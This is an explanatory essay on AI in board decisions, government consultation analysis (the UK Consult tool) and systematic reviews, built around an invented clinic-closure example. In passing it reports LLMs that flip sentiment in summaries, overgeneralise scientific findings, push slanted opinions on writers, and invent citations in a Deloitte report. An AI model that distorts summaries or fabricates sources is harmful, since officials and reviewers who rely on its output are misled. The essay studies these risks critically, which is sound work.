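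Confidentiality is the more familiar worry. According to OnBoard, consumer AI services by default use what people upload to train their models, so a director who summarises a planned takeover may be giving the plans to an outside company. Paying for a subscription doesn't necessarily make directors more careful. In the Norwegian study, 46% of directors with a paid personal account had shared strategic information with an AI tool, compared with 42% of those with an account provided through an organisation and 18% of those with a free one. A personal account is also less likely than an organisational one to have gone through any security check.

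Boards may not know how often directors upload board materials to public AI tools. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which board materials had gone into an unapproved tool. This could be because directors ask ChatGPT only about general subjects, such as how a new technology works, or because nobody asks colleagues what they upload.

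AI can also create records that a board didn't intend to keep. Stern quotes Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence, who warns that if AI records everything directors say, investors might later obtain the recording in a lawsuit. A director's conversations with a chatbot could raise the same problem. If she asks it for the three weakest points in an acquisition and then votes for the deal, an opponent's lawyer would want to see the answer.

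A full transcript could either preserve disagreement or discourage it. Ordinary minutes leave out a good deal, often on purpose, and a transcript would keep an objection that a tactful secretary might have dropped. But a director who knows that every word is being kept may never make the objection. AI-drafted minutes, by contrast, risk losing a condition like the medical director's bus service. In OnBoard's survey, 53% of the directors who use AI use it to write or tidy minutes.

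#### What board policies cover

Where boards have rules on AI, the rules mostly protect documents. Among the public companies in Deloitte's survey, 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege, 26% had rules on acceptable use, such as which tools directors may use, and 21% had guidance on legal matters, disclosure or record-keeping. Only 8% expected directors to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. A director who uses an approved tool in a secure portal could therefore comply with most of these policies and still base a vote on a wrong figure.

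According to figures from Diligent and Corporate Board Member reported by Morrison (2026) in *AI*, 54% of directors have no AI policy, 24% come under a company-wide policy, 15% have an informal one, and only 6% have a formal policy for the board. A company-wide policy may cover customer data in detail but not how directors should use AI when preparing to vote on a merger.

OnBoard argues that policies make boards better. In its survey, 88% of respondents whose boards had an enforced policy said their board's effectiveness had improved over the past year, compared with 55% of those with no policy. This measures perceived change rather than how effective the boards are, and only 32 respondents had an enforced policy. OnBoard also acknowledges that their boards were more likely to be corporate, larger or well resourced, any of which could explain the difference.

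In OnBoard's survey, AI use was higher where policies were stricter. The share using AI to anticipate questions from the board was 12% where there was no policy and 67% where there was an enforced one. If a policy reassures people that a tool is safe for confidential papers, they may also start to trust its answers more, though the survey can't show whether this happens. A board that approves a secure tool should therefore say that its approval covers the tool's security and not the advice the tool gives.

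Directors' institutes can help set expectations here, though their advice is not legally binding. In Stern's article for the magazine of the UK's Institute of Directors, Pantelides asks boards to decide for themselves which decisions must remain human-led, which they can delegate to AI, and how open to be about AI's role.

A board could turn those questions into a short policy on judgement, alongside its confidentiality policy. The board might ask directors to note their own view before they consult an AI system, and to tell the meeting when a figure or objection came from one. For any figure that could change the vote, the minutes could record the page it came from and the director who checked it.

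## AI in policy drafting and public consultations

Governments often consult the public before settling a policy. Officials publish a proposal, read the responses, group them into themes, summarise them for ministers, turn them into options and write the policy. A consultation can bring in objections from people who know something the department doesn't. AI can now do some of the work at every step, and at each one an objection can disappear, become milder or gain more weight than it deserves.

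Suppose the organisation that runs the rehabilitation clinic consults the public about closing it and receives 1,000 responses. Most are about travel, jobs and money. Twenty say that a local family gave the land on condition that it stayed a clinic, and that the descendants can take it back if the clinic closes. If they are right, the organisation can't sell the site and loses much of its case for closure, regardless of how many people mentioned the condition.

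### How the Consult tool sorts responses

The UK government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for officials, made a tool called Consult to analyse consultations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe its first test on a live one, about the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. It works in four steps:

1. Software groups similar answers to each question, proposes a long list of themes and condenses it into a shorter one.
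2. Officials read both lists with some example answers, and merge, split, rename or add themes.
3. An LLM reads every answer and assigns it whichever themes on the final list seem to fit.
4. Officials check and correct the assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

In the second step, officials can restore a distinction, as the Scottish officials did when they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. They can also lose a distinction by merging a small theme into a larger one to keep the list short.

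An official who pastes consultation responses into an ordinary chatbot gets a much cruder analysis. *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* reports that when the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) tried this, the chatbot assigned themes inconsistently and left out some responses.

### Speed, wider reading and consistency

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry, in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the manual method can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and take months. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis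 Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the department's separate tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

These estimates come from the organisations that built the tools, and sorting responses is only part of the job. Makinson and colleagues found that agreeing on the list of themes took the Scottish officials a lot of time and effort, and got no easier with practice. But the officials said the time saved on sorting let them think more about what the responses meant.

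AI can also process every response, whereas people usually draw up the list of themes from a sample. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200. If officials read a random 100 of the clinic's 1,000 responses, there is a 12% chance that they see none of the twenty about the land. If they read 200, the chance falls to about 1%. If only one person had mentioned the land, the chance of missing it would be 90% with a sample of 100 and 80% with 200. Processing every response removes this risk, though the tool may still leave the point out of its list of themes.

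People also sort consultation responses inconsistently. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits, and two reviewers gave the same answer identical themes only 65% of the time. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Gilardi and colleagues in which trained annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time, while two runs of ChatGPT agreed 97% of the time on a setting that makes its output less random. Such consistency would reduce what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise, but a model that misreads a response would probably misread it on both runs.

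### What the agreement scores measure

The evaluations score Consult by comparing its themes with a reviewer's. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer marks a response "cost" and "travel" and the tool marks it only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluations calculate this for each response and take the average.

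| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured (0.81 in an earlier evaluation) | Median of 23 seconds per response |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 | 22 hours in total |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 | Median of 19 seconds per response |

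The scores look good, but in the Scottish and benefits tests the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed the ones they disagreed with. A reviewer who saved every response without reading it would have given the tool a perfect score. The reviewers were evidently more careful than that, because they spent longer on longer responses and made thousands of changes, but automation bias could still have raised the scores.

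In the Department for Transport's evaluation, the department's AI tool scored 0.75 when people sorted the responses without seeing its work, and 0.93 when they started from its output and edited it. The department names anchoring as a risk, but anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions and different reviewers, and the second covered only 720 responses.

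The evidence that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other is also weaker than it appears. In the benefits evaluation, the score for agreement between human reviewers (0.710) came from a first phase with two reviewers per response, while the score for agreement between Consult and a reviewer (0.816) came from a second phase with one reviewer per response. Between the phases, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes, which may have made the themes easier to apply.

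For responses from a campaign about disability benefits, Consult's agreement scores with the two reviewers in the first phase were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In the second phase, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging. The increase may come from better themes, but it may also come from reviewers making fewer changes.

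For the water review, the UK government reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. Consult's lead is much smaller on the F1 scores in the table, which are a fairer comparison.

Together, the evaluations are decent evidence that these tools sort common themes about as well as people do. They also found no meaningful difference in accuracy between groups of respondents. In the benefits consultation, for example, Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from those who did not. This is reassuring about how accurately the tools handle responses from minority groups, but it is little evidence of how well they capture minority opinions, because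 a disabled respondent may make the same point as everyone else.

### Twenty responses out of a thousand

Suppose that each of the clinic's 1,000 responses gives one common reason, such as travel or jobs, and that twenty of them also raise the condition on the land. Tool A identifies every common reason correctly but misses the land all twenty times. Its F1 score is 1 for 980 responses and 0.67 for the other twenty:

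(980 × 1 + 20 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 0.993

Tool B finds the land all twenty times, but adds one wrong theme to 300 of the other responses. Its precision for those is 0.5, so their F1 is also 0.67:

(700 × 1 + 300 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 0.90

A department that chose by score would buy Tool A, which has lost the only objection that could stop the closure.

The evaluations also test whether Consult ranks the themes in the same order as the reviewers do. The Incubator for AI argues that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts. In the benefits consultation, a theme's place in the two rankings differed by only half a place on average. But the test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so the theme of the land, which appears in 2%, could not affect the result.

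Small differences at the top of a ranking can matter too. On one Scottish question, no theme moved more than one place between the reviewers' ranking and Consult's, but the first and second themes swapped. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer depending on which ranking was used.

#### When an objection has no theme

An analysis can miss an objection that isn't on its list of reasons. In the Scottish test, Consult and the reviewers could each mark a response "Other" if it gave a reason outside the list. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". Without those corrections, a dashboard would have counted some people who gave a reason as having given none.

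Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or to record that a response was negative, so the figure of 793 overstates the number of objections missing from the list. They also realised later that the AI's original long list had contained most of the missing objections. People had therefore removed some of them when they shortened the list, and the officials concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more.

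In the benefits test, reviewers could mark a response "None of the above", but Consult could not. Reviewers did so for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 of the 70,738 in the second phase. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this low rate as a sign that the list had not missed any common theme. But the rate can also be low when the list has missed a less common one. If the twenty responses about the land were the only ones outside the clinic's list, the rate would be 2%.

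People found those responses by reading them. After the Scottish test, the UK government said in a press release that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard. But officials would be unlikely to search for "land" unless they already knew there was a problem with the land. The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a broader release in 2027.

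The Department for Transport's tool has a separate step that looks for "golden insights", rare points that may matter to the policy. The department reports that the tool found 90% of them. However, the reviewers started from the tool's own list and read only a random sample of responses, so they would not have counted a rare point as missed if it appeared in neither.

Officials could also ask an LLM whether each response claims that the proposal is unlawful, impossible or based on a factual mistake. If the model flagged 18 of the twenty responses about the land and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980, officials would have 67 responses to read, which is a day's work at most. They need to recognise only one of the 18, because a lawyer can then check the deed. The main danger is that the model misinterprets this kind of condition and so misses all twenty responses, so officials should also read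 some of the unflagged ones.

### False weight

AI can make an objection look more popular than it is. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports research on a 2023 UK consultation about smoking and vaping. Of 118,756 submissions, 90,835 were machine-generated, and all but two of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials removed the machine-generated submissions, and 79.6% of the remaining responses supported restrictions. If they had counted every submission, support would have been about 19%.

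The officials caught the fakes because they came from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. An LLM can now word each fake differently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz, who warns that AI could quickly delegitimise public consent and notes that people in the UK can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications.

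People with genuine objections also use AI, and this may alter how officials receive them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers' perceptions of writers and their opinions differ systematically when the writers use AI. An official who discards every response that sounds like a chatbot would lose some genuine objections. If an objection cites a condition on the land, for example, officials can check whether the condition is valid without checking who wrote the objection. Fake responses do the most damage when officials treat the number of responses as a measure of support. That number is a poor measure even without fakes, because people choose whether to respond.

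Officials may also read some responses more closely than others. In the water review, staff read stakeholders' responses themselves as well as analysing them with AI. This protects the detail in a water company's submission. But under the same approach, if a law firm and a neighbour of the clinic both mentioned the land, only the law firm could be confident that a person would read its explanation.

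### How summaries change the framing

Once officials have the themes, someone has to summarise them in a few pages. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a study by Alessa and colleagues, who had LLMs summarise product reviews. The summaries changed the reviews' sentiment in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews.

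The gap of 32 percentage points is an estimate for bad summaries, not typical ones. If a quarter of summaries had that effect and the rest had none, the average would be about 8 points, and probably lower because the researchers chose extreme cases. Three of the six models were small, and the best known was GPT-3.5-turbo, now very old. The participants also faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas an official has a professional reason to check. Still, the researchers tested 18 ways of reducing such problems and found none that worked consistently.

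Models can also drop details that come late in a text. This matters for consultations because polite people often put their objection last. A response might open by welcoming the plan to modernise services, then mention in its fourth paragraph that the organisation isn't free to use the land however it likes. A summary based mainly on the opening would make the respondent look like a supporter.

An objection can also weaken gradually without anyone stating a falsehood. The twenty responses say that the family can reclaim the land if the clinic closes. The theme becomes "concerns about the history of the site". The summary reports that "a small number of respondents valued the site's heritage", and the options paper proposes closure with a commemorative plaque. Each writer has worked fairly from the previous document, but the legal obstacle has been lost.

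Readers can't catch errors in an AI-generated summary if they can't trace its claims to the submissions. Canada's government used several LLMs to analyse more than 11,000 submissions on its AI strategy. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* (2026) points out that the published summary describes what respondents "strongly emphasized" without saying who or how many held the view. The ministry said that people had reviewed the work at several stages and that the system sorted at least 90% of responses successfully, but it did not explain how it judged success. The failures, up to 10% of responses, could be random or could include every unusual objection.

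### Writing the policy with a slanted assistant

An official who drafts policy options with an AI assistant may take on its opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side, using a language model of the GPT-3 generation. A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

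Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this further in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about public questions while an AI assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions, and their views in a later survey moved towards the assistant's position. The questions included standardised testing, the death penalty and votes for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people already have opinions on these subjects, which makes the result more worrying than a shift on unfamiliar ones. Warning participants about the bias did not remove the effect, so a notice above the text box is unlikely to be enough.

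The researchers deliberately built in the slant, and the participants worked without the support of a department. An official knows more about the policy than they did, and colleagues and lawyers will usually edit the draft. The experiments therefore show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in a ministry. An ordinary assistant would also be less openly biased than one built to argue a side.

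Colleagues are a weaker safeguard if they use the same AI assistant, because it can push all their drafts in the same direction. If three officials who disagree about closing a clinic each write a section with it, the editor may wrongly conclude that they agree.

As with other AI advice, officials can first write down their own view, including the policy options and the strongest objection to each. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites findings that AI writing assistants can encourage mental shortcuts and hinder people from generating ideas, which is another reason to start without AI.

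### Checks on the final text

Governments already use AI late in lawmaking. Stokel-Walker reports that the Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and that New Zealand's legislative drafting office has tested it for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause. Mistakes at this stage are dangerous because fewer people will check the work afterwards.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to the report, the department's top lawyer told staff that the rules did not have to be perfect, only good enough. Because this was only a plan, it does not show how such rules turn out. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, which gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. But a department that relies on those comments to catch mistakes shifts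 the checking from its own experts to whoever responds. If it also sorts the comments with AI, it could miss the one from the only engineer who noticed a wrong safety limit.

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report, worth about A$440,000, on Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Reviews by the firm and the government department missed these errors, which Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found after publication. The corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

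The department said that the recommendations had not changed. This may be true, because the firm had other evidence, but it leaves unclear what the invented sources had been supporting. Anyone could have discovered that the sources did not exist by looking them up, but when a draft leaves out a real objection there is no footnote to check, so the omission is harder to notice.

AI can help find mistakes as well. In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that checks draft laws. Stokel-Walker reports that it flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax a month, and that the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Such a tool can catch inconsistencies in the text it is given, but it would miss the family's claim to the clinic's land unless someone had kept those twenty responses.

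The health organisation could therefore keep a list of every objection that would stop or substantially change the closure if it were true, however few people raised it. An official would record the original wording of each objection, who checked it and what they found. The organisation could send each entry to a few of the people who raised the objection before publishing the decision, and ask whether it still matches what they meant.

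## AI in research synthesis and the fate of conflicting evidence

The health organisation can learn from a consultation what people fear about closing the clinic, but not whether patients would recover as well if therapists treated them at home. To find that out, it could commission a systematic review, which gathers all the available evidence on one question using methods that other researchers can repeat.

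In an invented example, ten randomised trials have compared rehabilitation at home with rehabilitation in a clinic. Each reports the difference in patients' scores on a walking test, and a positive number means that the home patients did better:

| Patients | Result of each trial, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with someone (six trials) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.33 |
| Lived alone (four trials) | 0, −1, −1, −2 | −1 |
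| All ten trials | | 1 |

Each trial has a standard error of 1 point, so chance alone would typically shift its result by about a point.

### From a question to a conclusion

A review team begins by choosing a question and writing a protocol, a plan for selecting and combining studies. An LLM can suggest questions and draft the protocol, but there is no correct answer to check a question against, so people have to judge the draft themselves. If the LLM limits the question to patients with someone at home to help them, the team will exclude four of the ten trials, however carefully it does the rest of the review.

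The team then searches databases of published research. LLMs can write the search queries, and AI agents can look for papers on their own. Testers usually measure a tool's sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it finds, against a list that people have already compiled. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, reports that some AI search tools have found fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search captured. If a tool misses trials at random, the result is less certain but doesn't favour either side. But if it missed the four trials of people living alone because they appeared in nursing journals it doesn't cover, the average would rise from 1 to 2.33 and the evidence would look unanimous.

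A search can return thousands of records. The team screens their titles and abstracts, then reads the full text of those that remain. An LLM can apply the team's criteria to each record. Testers measure its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of irrelevant records that it rejects. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because, if only ten of 5,000 records are relevant, a tool that rejects everything is 99.8% accurate. People miss studies too. One person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). If the team loses only the trial with a result of −2, the average rises to 1.33.

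Next, the team extracts each study's results and details. An LLM can read them from the text and tables, and testers count how many it gets right. Some errors matter far more than others, so people often have to judge the type and severity of each one, as Thomas and Hair note in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. If the tool confuses the home group with the clinic group and records −2 as 2, the average rises to 1.4, so misreading the trial distorts the average more than leaving it out would. A tool can also mistake a standard error for a standard deviation. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, that makes the result look ten times as precise as it is and gives it 100 times its proper weight.

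The team also assesses the risk of bias, meaning the chance that a study's design distorted its result, perhaps because many patients dropped out. LLMs can fill in the standard checklists. Experts often disagree about the answers, so testers tend to measure how closely the tool agrees with people, after correcting for chance agreement. If the tool wrongly rates the trials of people living alone as at high risk of bias, the team may exclude them, and the review would lose their results just as if the search had missed them.

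Finally, the team may pool the results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Each study's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. Ordinary statistical software can calculate the average, and an LLM can write the code, which someone can test on data with a known answer. The team then writes its conclusion, which an LLM can also draft. Testers can compare the draft's claims with those in the studies.

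### Measuring how much studies disagree

Studies of the same treatment rarely give identical results, even if the treatment works equally well everywhere. Heterogeneity is the variation that remains once chance has had its share. To estimate it, a review team first calculates

Q = the sum of w × (study's result − pooled average)²

where w is the study's weight. Every weight in the example is 1, because every standard error is 1. The six trials of people living with someone contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 12, and the four trials of people living alone contribute 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18, so Q is 30.

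If all ten trials were measuring the same true effect, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom (df), the number of studies minus one, which is 9. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − df) / Q = (30 − 9) / 30 = 0.70

About 70% of the variation between the trials reflects real differences, and the rest is due to chance. If Q is smaller than df, the formula gives a negative number, which the team sets to zero.

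Studies can disagree and still have an I² of zero. Suppose the ten trials had given the same results with a quarter as many patients. Each standard error would be 2, each weight a quarter, and Q 7.5, so I² would be zero. The results would be just as far apart, but chance could explain the differences.

The pooled average also looks more certain than it should if the team ignores heterogeneity. If the team assumes that every trial shares one true effect, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.4 to 1.6 points, a clear but modest benefit. A random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between trials, gives the same average but a wider interval, from −0.1 to 2.1, so home treatment might be no better on average.

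Whether people lived alone probably explains the conflict. When the team calculates Q separately for people who lived alone and people who did not, it gets 2 and 1.3, both below their degrees of freedom. The trials agree within each group, and nearly all of the disagreement is between the groups. The team should still treat this explanation with care, because the trials of people living alone may have differed in other ways, such as how often a therapist visited.

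Suppose an LLM summarises the review for the clinic committee as "Ten trials found that home rehabilitation produces slightly better walking than clinic rehabilitation." This describes the average fairly, but if 80% of the clinic's patients live alone, the expected average effect across all its patients is 0.2 × 2.33 + 0.8 × (−1), or about −0.3 points. The staff representative may already have argued that isolated patients would suffer. If her colleagues read only the summary, they would think the research had proved her wrong, even though four of the trials support her view.

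### Summaries that claim more than the papers

LLMs can exaggerate even when they summarise a single paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared almost 5,000 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA, with the original abstracts and articles. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, which is the top of the range rather than the rate for a typical model.

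A common way to exaggerate is to turn a result about certain patients into a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantity. "Patients in six trials walked better after treatment at home" becomes "home rehabilitation improves walking", which leaves out the people living alone. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, scientists and LLMs interpret such statements and found differences. A scientist might therefore approve a sentence she considers suitably cautious, while a director might read it as covering every patient.

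Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in LLM summaries as in human summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as nearly five times more likely, which treats odds as probabilities. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, the ratio would imply that 35% of LLM summaries did, and if 40% did, it would imply 76%. Both differences are large, but less than fivefold. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* adds that experts wrote the human summaries, that most of the papers were medical, and that the researchers tried only a few kinds of prompt.

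Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may expect a more reliable summary if they tell ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but that the findings prove the opposite. The newer models in the test also tended to do worse than the older ones. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the trend is a reason not to assume that later versions have fixed the problem. A review team could test its own model on a few papers whose limits it knows well, and count the claims in the summaries that go beyond what the papers support.

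### The strongest case for automation

None of this means that people do the rest of a review well. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system called otto-SR that screens articles, extracts data and assesses the risk of bias. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks:

| Task | Reference standard | otto-SR | Researchers |
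|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 32,357 records from five reviews | The original reviews' decisions after reading the full text | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Extracting 4,495 data points from 495 studies | The original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Assessing bias in 345 studies | The original assessments after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three checklists | Not compared |

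At these rates, if a search returned 5,000 records and ten were relevant, otto-SR would miss about one trial in every three such reviews, while the researchers would miss nearly two in each. Either would leave around 100 irrelevant records for someone to remove. The researchers' miss rate was higher than the 13% that Flemyng and colleagues give for one person screening abstracts, so a stronger human team might have narrowed the gap.

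The reference standard for screening is also imperfect because it treats the original reviews as correct. If a review team rejected a relevant study and otto-SR included it, the study counts as otto-SR's mistake. The standard for extraction is better, because the adjudicators rechecked the original data without knowing where each answer came from.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 of Cochrane's reviews of health research. The searches covered 146,276 records. In at least half of the reviews, otto-SR did not wrongly exclude any studies. It found 114 eligible studies where the original teams had found 64, though some may have been published after the original reviews. With these studies, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in a third. A change in a quarter of the reviews is a good argument for updating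 them more often. If the original teams had overlooked conflicting trials, automation would have revealed a disagreement missing from their reviews.

It is less clear how much of this the LLMs did alone. The June 2025 version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* claimed that LLMs could conduct reviews autonomously with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract drops that phrase and says that two people checked the data used for the new pooled results. The evidence therefore supports otto-SR with human checking more strongly than otto-SR alone.

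As of 2026, the system's developers had not released it publicly, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, so outsiders have had little chance to test it. Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in a study called CESAR. It chose them from 48 submissions and expects results in the latter part of 2026. Author teams will use the tools on about 15 review updates, so the study should show whether the tools work for people who did not build them.

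Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that the CESAR team set its standards in advance. For screening, it will drop any tool whose sensitivity is below 80%, or whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 95%. A tool that found 18 of 20 relevant studies could continue, because its true sensitivity might be above 95%. A tool that found 180 of 200 would be dropped despite the same 90% score, because the larger sample makes a true sensitivity of 95% implausible.

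### When several teams use similar tools

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) gives health organisations a reason to doubt summaries even when several agree. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank every sentence in 120 web documents by importance, and kept each model's top fifth. They compared these choices with 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on a website that one of the researchers runs. When a reader had highlighted more than a fifth of a document's sentences, they kept a random selection of those highlights equal to a fifth of the document's sentences.

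Both people and models tend to pick sentences from certain parts of a document, and sentences of certain lengths. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtracted the overlap that position and length would predict. In a document of median length, with 70 sentences, each party picks 14:

| Pair | Sentences in common | Predicted from position and length | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
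| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed more than most pairs of models. The median pair's excess was about 1.3 sentences, a little over twice the readers' figure, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. This was also true of GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which the researchers tested after the main analysis.

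Part of the gap comes from the method. When the researchers drew GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's sentences at random from longer lists, as they had done for readers, the gap halved but remained clear. Also, only the models were given an instruction. A student might highlight a definition and a journalist a quotation, but they would probably agree more if asked to pick the most important sentences. When one model was given two different goals, it agreed with itself much less, but was still relatively more consistent than two readers were with each other.

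Like Parikh's census of one-word answers, the study measured agreement, not correlated error. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite research that comes closer to measuring correlated error, in which Goel and colleagues found that models' errors on multiple-choice benchmarks become more alike as the models become more capable.

Suppose the health organisation, a ministry and a university each ask a different LLM to summarise the ten rehabilitation trials, and all three summaries leave out the sentence about people living alone. If the LLMs tend to make the same errors, the three summaries provide little more evidence than one, as with the shared adviser earlier, though a reader might count them as three confirmations. The study used ordinary web pages, so whether LLMs would overlook the same sentence in medical papers is untested.

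The same reasoning applies to choosing who should double-check a screening tool. Suppose the tool misses 3.3% of relevant studies, and the team keeps any study that either the tool or a second screener accepts. A person who misses 13%, independently of the tool, would cut the combined loss to about 0.4%. A second LLM would do better only if it caught more than 87% of the studies the first had missed. Even an LLM that misses very few studies overall might not manage this, because the two models may well miss the same ones. The person should screen before seeing the tool's decisions, because automation bias could otherwise lead her to miss the same studies as the tool.

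### What the review organisations require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence publish reviews on subjects from medicine to social policy and conservation. In their joint statement, Flemyng and colleagues allow review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI.

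Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements. This includes deciding which studies are eligible, extracting data, assessing bias, combining results, rating how certain the evidence is, and drafting text about its overall strength. They generally needn't declare help with spelling or grammar. For anything they do declare, they should report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use
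- what they used it for, and at which steps
- why they consider it sound, including how they validated it
- any financial or other interest they have in it
- its limitations, and how these might affect the review

In *AI and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, Scotti, Gainey and colleagues examined 2,253 reviews and found that the share reporting the use of machine learning rose from 0.6% in 2018 to 12.8% in 2024. They suspect that some teams used it without reporting it.

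The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers that more than 30 people from different organisations helped to write. RAISE distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means that people check the tool's outputs before using them. Validation means that the team tests the tool within its own review and relies on it if it performs well enough. The 2026 edition treats the main uses of LLMs as follows, according to Cochrane, Thomas and Hair, and Nested Knowledge:

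| Use | Position in RAISE |
|---|---|
| Exploring the literature with an AI agent | Acceptable, but not as part of the formal search |
| Suggesting a question or drafting a protocol | People must verify the output |
| Screening, extracting data or assessing bias | The team must validate the tool within the review |
| Combining numerical results across studies | Not acceptable |

The last row comes only from Nested Knowledge, which warns that its guide is its own interpretation. The row is consistent with a slide by Thomas and Hair that reads "Summarisation is not synthesis". Synthesis involves checking whether the studies can sensibly be combined and whether the answer holds under a different method. An LLM can summarise ten trials fluently without checking either.

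These are sensible rules, but Flemyng acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how accurate a tool must be. A team could set its threshold after seeing the results, or validate the tool only on trials whose findings agree. The rehabilitation team would do better to include some trials with conflicting findings in its test, and to check that the tool finds those as reliably as the rest.

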